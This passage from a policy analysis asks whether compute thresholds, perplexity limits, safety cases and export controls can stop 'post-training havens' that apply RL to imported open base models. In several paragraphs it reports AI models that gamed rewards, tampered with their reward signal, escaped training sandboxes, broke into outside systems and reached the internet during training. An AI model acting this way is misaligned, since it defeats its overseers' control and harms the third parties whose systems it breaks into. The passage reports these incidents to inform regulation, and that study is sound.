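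The answer also changes if the company uses less compute. If its post-training used a quarter of the base's compute, it would normally not become a provider, even if it sold the model in Paris. For a base like Llama 3.1 405B, that allows up to 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training, which would cost $7 million to $16 million at the two prices used in earlier sections. Premise 3 is strongest in this version of the case, because a company could do far more RL than most published runs without taking on any of the pretraining developer's duties.

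### What a count of operations misses

A fairly small RL run can make a model much more capable than its total compute suggests. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 20 percent for RL. The total is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. If Epoch AI's ninefold estimate for o1 holds here, the model would do as well on very hard science questions as one pretrained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and given no reasoning training.

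Compute used after training isn't counted either. A model that can reason usefully for ten times as long becomes more capable when a user pays for the extra tokens, but its training total stays the same. If Tillman is right that newer models can keep improving when they reason for longer than they did in training, the gap between a model's counted compute and its ability will widen.

The danger of an RL run also depends on what it rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a large model on 80 of the company's own RL environments where a model could earn reward by cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it, and attack other companies' systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training,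 the same model didn't misbehave to the same degree. A FLOP threshold therefore treats two runs of the same size alike, even though their risks can be very different.

Compute is still easier to estimate and check than most alternatives, and each proposal to replace or supplement it would make estimating or checking somewhat harder.

### Rules for companies and tests of capability

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. They argue that a trigger tied to one model is too narrow because many of the risks come from a developer's overall conduct, including its security, internal use of models and research. A trigger based on a company's annual spending also avoids the need to decide where pretraining ends.

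Anthropic's proposed framework of June 2026 would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models. A federal judge could halt a model at the Commerce Department's request, but only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also override some state AI laws. It is an early draft and has several competitors.

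A rule based on a company's research spending or revenue works better for the largest developers than for havens. Cursor's training for Composer 2 cost perhaps $12 million to $28 million, and a start-up could spend that much every year and stay far below a $1 billion research budget. If it kept its model for private use, it would earn no revenue from it either. Such rules can be defended on the grounds that today's greatest dangers probably come from the few companies with the most resources. That defence is reasonable if the concern is general parity, but much weaker if the concern is a fixed level of danger, which costs less to reach each year.

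Capability tests apply regardless of how a developer got its result. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company placed its Astra model at that level. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

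Such a test is useful against a haven because it holds a model built on an imported base to the same standard as any other model. But somebody has to run the test, and the developer has to provide the model. A poor test can also miss an ability that more inference or a little extra training would reveal. And testing comes after at least some of the training, when the model may already be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test.

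Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed rules that would apply earlier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the legislation he outlined on 30 November would require a risk assessment before companies train an advanced model or use it internally. Independent testing would follow, and the government could block unsafe models. Amodei also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. If "train" includes post-training, the assessment would apply to a large RL run on an old base model. Critics in Congress, including Greg Casar, want a ban on systems too powerful for humans to control.

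### A separate limit for post-training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Countries could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

The lower figure for post-training directly addresses the haven problem. Many base models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already exist, and anyone can download some of them. An agreement that only stopped new pretraining would leave every signatory free to keep improving those models by RL. After GPT-4, OpenAI got more than two years of progress from base models of similar quality, which suggests that the improvement could be large.

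The limit would affect current practice. RL for the larger Olmo 3 model, at about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, would be legal. Nvidia's run for Llama-Nemotron Ultra would be close to the limit, and the RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro would be roughly 9 to 21 times the limit. Cursor's own share of the compute for Composer 2 would be about 180 times the limit, although some of that went to continued pretraining.

Enforcing such a limit depends on finding fairly small clusters. The draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's RL run took 140,000 H100-hours, so 16 chips would need about a year to repeat it. The monitoring threshold therefore suits the post-training limit rather well, since a hidden cluster below the threshold would take a long time to reach the limit. But monitoring clusters this small would be far more intrusive than monitoring only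 those with tens of thousands of chips.

The limit also needs a legal line between the stages of training. A developer that labelled RL as continued pretraining would get ten times the allowance, unless inspectors could examine the data and the scoring. A developer could also generate good rollouts with one model and use them as pretraining data for another. A single numerical limit would also treat an RL run that teaches cyberattacks the same as one that teaches school arithmetic. MIRI would answer that when the aim is a ban, a blunt rule is safer than one that relies on predicting which abilities will emerge.

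### Limits on log-perplexity

OpenAI's proposal instead concentrates on the base model. Along with OpenAI's log-perplexity series, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The model that began solving open mathematical problems had a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70.

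He defends the measure by pointing out that OpenAI has found log-perplexity informative since its earliest language models, while tests of particular skills go out of date within a few years. The score also doesn't depend on whether people or AI systems made the improvement. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee known as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, who thought perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone because more efficient use of compute is a large part of the current acceleration. A developer that finds a way to train the same base model with a quarter of the compute would gain room under a FLOP limit but not under a perplexity limit.

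The log-perplexity measure has an obvious gap when applied to a post-training haven because, as Pachocki concedes, it doesn't capture the gains from reasoning. An importer could multiply its RL compute a hundredfold without changing the log-perplexity of its base model. Mowshowitz objects that the measure misses "at least half the picture".

The proposal would work better against havens if it applied to the original developers. If the leading companies agreed not to build a base model below some log-perplexity, a haven couldn't import one. It would have to apply RL to a weaker base, and the evidence on base models suggests that this would make general parity substantially harder to reach. Every company capable of pretraining such a base would have to join, including those that publish their weights, because a single release below the limit would give havens access to one.

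Verification is also difficult. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI computed its scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them, and that the company left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Successive limits are hard to set because nobody knows the lowest possible score on a given text. Pachocki expects that near that floor, a smaller fall in perplexity will bring a larger gain in intelligence, so equal steps in the score would allow increasingly large steps in ability.

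OpenAI did not propose perplexity as the only measurement, and the obvious one to add would be a capability test of the finished model after RL. Log-perplexity could then be used to limit which base models developers build, and the capability test could detect what post-training adds.

### How developers handled RL runs in 2026

While governments were still debating thresholds, the leading developers began to treat RL runs themselves as hazardous. In February, Anthropic rolled back three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model after the model learned to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and pile up caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a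 model could earn by cheating.

The Hugging Face break-in prompted longer interruptions at OpenAI. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported the pauses, after a briefing at which Pachocki spoke of urgency about similar development outside OpenAI. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments.

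Anthropic paused RL on unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks that summer, after its models had broken into real systems during tests. It built a classifier to detect attempts to escape from a training environment. Most of its RL had resumed by 31 August, though some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

OpenAI then proposed making the practice a rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the evidence-based argument that regulators demand in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that AI developers can't yet match that rigour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would, among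 other things, review tasks for rewards that invite cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and set up monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of the finished model.

OpenAI also suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the suspension to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which was out by 23 October, describes resuming frontier training behind stronger barriers. Agents testing those barriers had found new paths to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now considers frontier training responsible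 only without live internet access, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

A safety case applies to a training run, so it would cover an importer's RL as much as the original developer's. It would also cover the environments, which a FLOP count leaves out. It therefore suits a post-training haven better than the other proposals, provided that somebody has the power to require it there. So far these are voluntary measures by two companies, and a haven developer could save money by skipping them. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. Generating rollouts accounted for 43.8 percent of the cost of RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, so such monitoring would have added roughly 9 percent to the total cost of RL. The weeks of delay probably cost OpenAI far more than the monitoring.

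### Export controls on weights

A government could also try to stop a haven from obtaining the base model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to send the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to most countries. The rule exempted open weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

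After the rule was rescinded, American controls were aimed mainly at chips, with no licence requirement written specifically for model weights. The government could presumably still stop a transfer of closed models' weights with the export controls and emergency powers that Redwood Research discusses for departing companies. But neither the rescinded rule nor the remaining controls would prevent a haven from downloading a model that an American developer had published.

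China requires licences to export listed technologies, and since 2020 the list has included some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation. These controls haven't prevented Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi from publishing the weights of their leading models. The Chinese government could restrict future releases, which would matter to an importer that expects to replace its base model every year, but it couldn't recall weights already downloaded abroad.

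## What a haven would have to import and host

Anyone can download a published base model within hours, but chips, training tasks and experienced staff are harder to get. Premise 4 of the haven argument is that a haven can obtain all of them. Each input has different suppliers, and the American and Chinese governments have both begun to tighten access to the inputs they control.

### How far open-weight models trail

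A haven developer can get a base model by downloading an open release or by negotiating a licence, as Cursor did for Kimi. It could also steal one, and theft is a serious risk for the companies that hold the best models, but the haven argument doesn't depend on it.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its October 2025 estimate as about three months. Eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so the lag looks about twice as long when measured by OpenAI's progress.

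The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only skills used in cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months. AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

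Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found slightly longer lags.

| Who measured | Date (2026) | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General capability index | 4 months |
| CAISI, reported by Mondaq | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
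| AISI | July | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, reported by Mondaq | July | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

One reason to prefer the longer estimates is that developers can train towards public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve them badly, and that could exaggerate the gap on private tests.

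These comparisons are all between finished models, but an importer would care more about how far behind the base models are. A finished model can trail because its base is weak, because its developer did too little RL, or both. DeepSeek cited insufficient post-training compute as one reason for the gap. If that is the main reason, the base models trail the frontier by less than the finished models do, and an importer with more chips than DeepSeek could catch up.

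The base could also be worse than the finished model suggests. A developer can fine-tune a modest base on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, and get results that its own pretraining and RL wouldn't have produced. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models at writing software exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation.

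Training compute isn't conclusive evidence of a base model's strength either. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, the model behind Composer 2, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its speculative figure for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶. By these estimates, Kimi used about a ninetieth of the compute, yet it scores nearly the same on the index as Grok 4, which came out six months earlier. A base trained with relatively little compute may therefore still be strong, though a good index score doesn't prove that it is. The most useful evidence would be the log-perplexity of Kimi's or GLM's base on the text that OpenAI and Microsoft used, but nobody has published it.

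### Whether the releases will continue

Chinese developers provide practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* Developers outside China have also published weights, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, scored 5 points lower on Epoch AI's index than an Alibaba model released eleven days earlier.

In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to require an export licence for the core technology of the largest models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

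- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train. No released Chinese model has come close, and the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's ten best in a mainstream evaluation, which could mean overall performance or a single specialised skill.

The ranking test matters most to a haven because it would cover the models most worth importing. Weights that are already public would stay exempt. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the measure as a proposal, although exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October.

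The ministry may not intend to stop open releases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, notes in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the ministry also plans automatic licences for open-source publication, with details to follow in the final rules. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing could shut off the supply. That seems right, and the possibility is enough to worry anyone whose plans depend on next year's release.

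Some developers already restrict what they release. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported in November that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before release. If a developer reduces these abilities by fine-tuning, an importer can probably restore them with RL. If the developer removes the relevant material from the pretraining data, the importer has to supply the missing knowledge.

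A haven that lost access to new releases could keep training the last base model it had downloaded. OpenAI's experience after GPT-4 suggests that this could bring large gains for a year or two, but the methods were new then and OpenAI's competitors also had yet to discover them. A haven would be applying known methods to an ageing base while its rivals applied them to better ones. Epoch AI's index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that pace, an importer that made no progress of its own would fall another 13 points behind in a year, in addition to the existing 8-point gap between open and closed models.

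A haven could also try to license a closed base model privately. An American developer could agree only if its government tolerated the deal, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department showed how quickly it can withdraw access. According to Mondaq, an unpublished letter ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to its two newest models until the company had export licences. Foreign users regained access to one of them after about three weeks. The remaining option is for the country to pretrain its own base model, but it would then no longer be a post-training haven.

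### Chips for a small run and a large one

The number of chips a haven needs depends on the size of the run, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed it achieves. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips have a "total processing performance" of 12 million, or 16,000 each. This measure, used in American export rules, is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 can therefore do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

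Suppose the updates run at 30 percent of that speed, as Epoch AI assumed for Nvidia's own RL run, and generation runs at 10 percent, in line with the ratio Xiaomi's costs imply. Updates make up three-quarters of the operations. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, a chip working on updates completes 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, and a chip generating rollouts completes a third as many. The last column of the table assumes generation is only a tenth as efficient as the updates, roughly as in *RollPacker*.

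| RL run, completed in 90 days | H100s for updates | H100s for generation | Total | Total if generation is inefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 13,900 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 96,000 | 96,000 | 193,000 | 418,000 |

At the $2 an hour that the Olmo team used for its estimate, the smaller run would cost about $28 million and the larger one about $830 million. Newer chips and less precise arithmetic would reduce the number of chips needed. Cursor, for instance, trained Composer 2 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips using a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers.

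The table covers only the final run. If final runs account for 10 to 23 percent of a developer's research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for three large companies, a haven producing one such model a year would need between 7,000 and 16,000 H100s running all year.

That is a large cluster for a start-up but not for a wealthy state. Microsoft used 16,000 faster chips to pretrain a single model. In May 2025, the Saudi company Humain announced a first order of 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, more than enough for the smaller run and its experiments. The same month, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi and said the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, that could power around 100,000 chips. These were plans, and either project could open late or serve other companies' customers.

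The larger run would occupy almost as many chips for three months as xAI had in Colossus when it launched Grok 4. Even if the chips in Abu Dhabi were twice as fast as H100s, the run would take up nearly all of the first phase there, which OpenAI helps to operate. The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the RL run would use fifteen times as much compute as training its base model did. In the chess experiments, the best share of total compute to spend on RL never exceeded about a third. Chess may represent language poorly, but a country with that many chips would probably still do better to spend some of them on pretraining. The haven strategy therefore makes most sense for runs nearer 10²⁵ FLOP.

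### Where the parts of a run can sit

A haven doesn't need to host all 6,400 chips. In ordinary pretraining, the chips exchange large amounts of data after every update, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast links. RL is easier to split across sites. The chips that generate rollouts need the current weights and a supply of tasks, and they send back text. The environments run mostly on ordinary processors and exchange only commands and results with the model.

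The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor split its reinforcement-learning work into four independent services for training, generating rollouts, running environments and evaluating the model. The main run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Cursor hired Fireworks AI to generate the rollouts, on clusters in the United States and Europe.

After each training step, the rollout clusters need the new weights. Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters, so at one byte each a full copy would be roughly a terabyte. But an RL update changes the weights only slightly, so Cursor sends only the compressed differences, a few gigabytes in all. At 10 gigabits a second, 5 gigabytes takes 4 seconds to send and a terabyte takes more than 13 minutes. The training cluster uploads the differences to a shared cloud storage folder, and each rollout cluster downloads them and rebuilds the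 model, so the rollout clusters need no direct link to the training cluster. They can switch to the new weights in the middle of a rollout.

Each environment is a small virtual computer with its own copy of a software project, and often a browser. Cursor's system could start more than 500 of them a second in each cluster and manage hundreds of thousands at once. It could also save a half-finished rollout and resume it after a fault. Services outside the training cluster failed several times during the run without stopping the training job.

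A haven could therefore host the update stage and rent the rest. In the example, the smaller run would require about 3,200 H100s at home even if generation were inefficient, because the extra chips would all be rented. Updates accounted for only 43.5 percent of the cost of RL for Xiaomi's Pro model, so more than half of that budget could have gone to suppliers in other countries.

Renting reduces the developer's secrecy and control. A foreign host that generates rollouts holds a complete working copy of the model, updated after every step, and can see the tasks. If the host stopped generating rollouts, the developer could move that work to its home cluster, but with the same chips the run would take at least twice as long.

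### Foreign rules on rented chips

A new American export rule makes that dependence more serious. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on access to American chips (BIS 2026). Since 19 November, a data centre anywhere in the world has needed a licence to provide more than 12 million units of processing performance from covered chips, about 750 H100s, to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. At the efficiency assumed above, 750 H100s could complete an RL run of about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

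A haven developer headquartered in, say, Brazil could come under the rule through its choice of partners, even though it isn't the target. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data centre whose customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a developer licensed a base model from a Chinese company and agreed to hand back its improved version, the data centre that trained it could need a licence.

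Dividing a run among several sites wouldn't necessarily help, since the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they work as one pool. It is less clear whether that includes clusters connected only through a shared storage folder, as Cursor's were. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that changes how it uses its chips can need a new authorisation for chips it has already installed.

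Buying the home cluster also requires American permission in many of the most likely havens. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule restores licence requirements for several groups of countries, including one that contains Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule also adds requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts recipients with an American headquarters or parent company. An American cloud company can therefore import chips into those five countries more easily than a local developer can. The simplest way for a haven to get chips on its own territory may be through a company subject to American law.

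Host governments are also starting to monitor data centres more closely. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that those in the country would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The processors that run environments are easier to get, because the American controls apply to advanced AI chips.

### Tasks, environments and staff

An RL run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs many tasks. With a model of 32 billion active parameters, it would generate about 39 trillion tokens. At 64 attempts per task and 50,000 tokens per attempt, the developer would need 12 million tasks if it used each one once, as Cursor does. At $2.30 per task, the tasks would cost as much as the compute, about $28 million. If the developer used each task 25 times, the most that did no significant harm in experiments by Tan and colleagues, it would need about 490,000 tasks and could spend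 $57 on each before they cost more than the compute.

Expert work costs far more than that. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that the start-up Mechanize was offering engineers $500,000 a year to build environments. It also reported, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Scale AI's shift towards RL work suggests that demand has grown since. Even a well-funded haven would have to generate most of its tasks automatically and save experts for designing templates, checking samples and writing the hardest problems.

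Most of this can cross borders easily. An environment is software, so a seller can deliver it over the internet, and the American chip rule doesn't cover it. Scale AI already sells to several competing developers. The Allen Institute gives its training data away, and Cursor's method of deleting a feature and asking the model to rebuild it works on any program with good tests. But a buyer still needs people who can judge the environments. Even Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of its own environments as faulty, and a less experienced developer would probably miss many of the faults.

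Cursor could choose training tasks to match what its customers ask for. A developer in a haven would have to guess what people want, or pay a company that knows, unless it had a popular product of its own.

Skilled staff move between countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, used to work for OpenAI, as Ding and Anderson mention. A new team would need such people because most of the work in RL is finding out what fails, as the Olmo team's development costs showed. Experienced researchers could help a haven avoid many failed experiments, though they would probably expect enough chips to work with.

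A haven can recruit individual researchers much more easily than it can attract an established laboratory, with its technology, from either of the two leading countries. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, but Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed. According to ChinaTalk, the October proposal would let them block such a sale through export controls, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

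### Keeping up with each new base

Cursor's timetable is the best argument that a haven could work. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download, on 27 January 2026. Starting from that model, Cursor released Composer 2 in March and Composer 2.5 in May. Composer 2.5 scored about the same on coding tests as Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released on 16 April. Cursor had never pretrained a large model, yet in coding it came within about a month of a leading laboratory. It also showed that a developer can rent computing capacity for generation on other continents. A rich state could afford the same amount of training several times over.

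But Cursor did this as an American company, with American chips and hosting and a product that many programmers already used. Government-backed national models have so far been less encouraging. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, which was by then more than a year old. Singapore's Sea-Lion uses Qwen. These projects show that importing a base has become normal, but neither is evidence that an importer can reach the frontier.

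An importer also has to repeat most of its training whenever it changes base model, because it can reuse its tasks, environments and software but can't simply transfer what the old model learned. For the smaller run, that means spending about another $28 million on compute and three months on the work each time. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, about a month before Cursor released Composer 2.5 on the older version, and K2.6 scored 3.4 points higher on Epoch AI's index. The alternative to retraining is to stay with the old base and do more RL than rivals do, which quickly becomes expensive if the gap between the bases is large.

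New base models are also getting bigger. Kimi K3 has more than twice as many parameters as K2.5, so an importer needs more memory just to load it. A future model of that size would also need a Chinese export licence if the October proposal became law. A haven's access to each new generation would therefore depend on whether the developer published the weights and on two governments' policies towards models and chips.

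A haven that depends on imported base models probably couldn't match the leading companies across all fields. It would receive each base after those companies had moved on, and RL in a few fields wouldn't make up the difference in the others. It probably could match them in one field, as long as new bases keep arriving and it can get several thousand chips. If it missed a generation or two, it could still be useful to customers who care more about price or permissive rules than about having the best model.

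A haven that sought only a fixed level of dangerous capability would have to import and host the least. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A haven that wanted a similar ability might need little or no RL. Ending new releases or restricting chip sales would do little to prevent this, because people around the world already have the weights.
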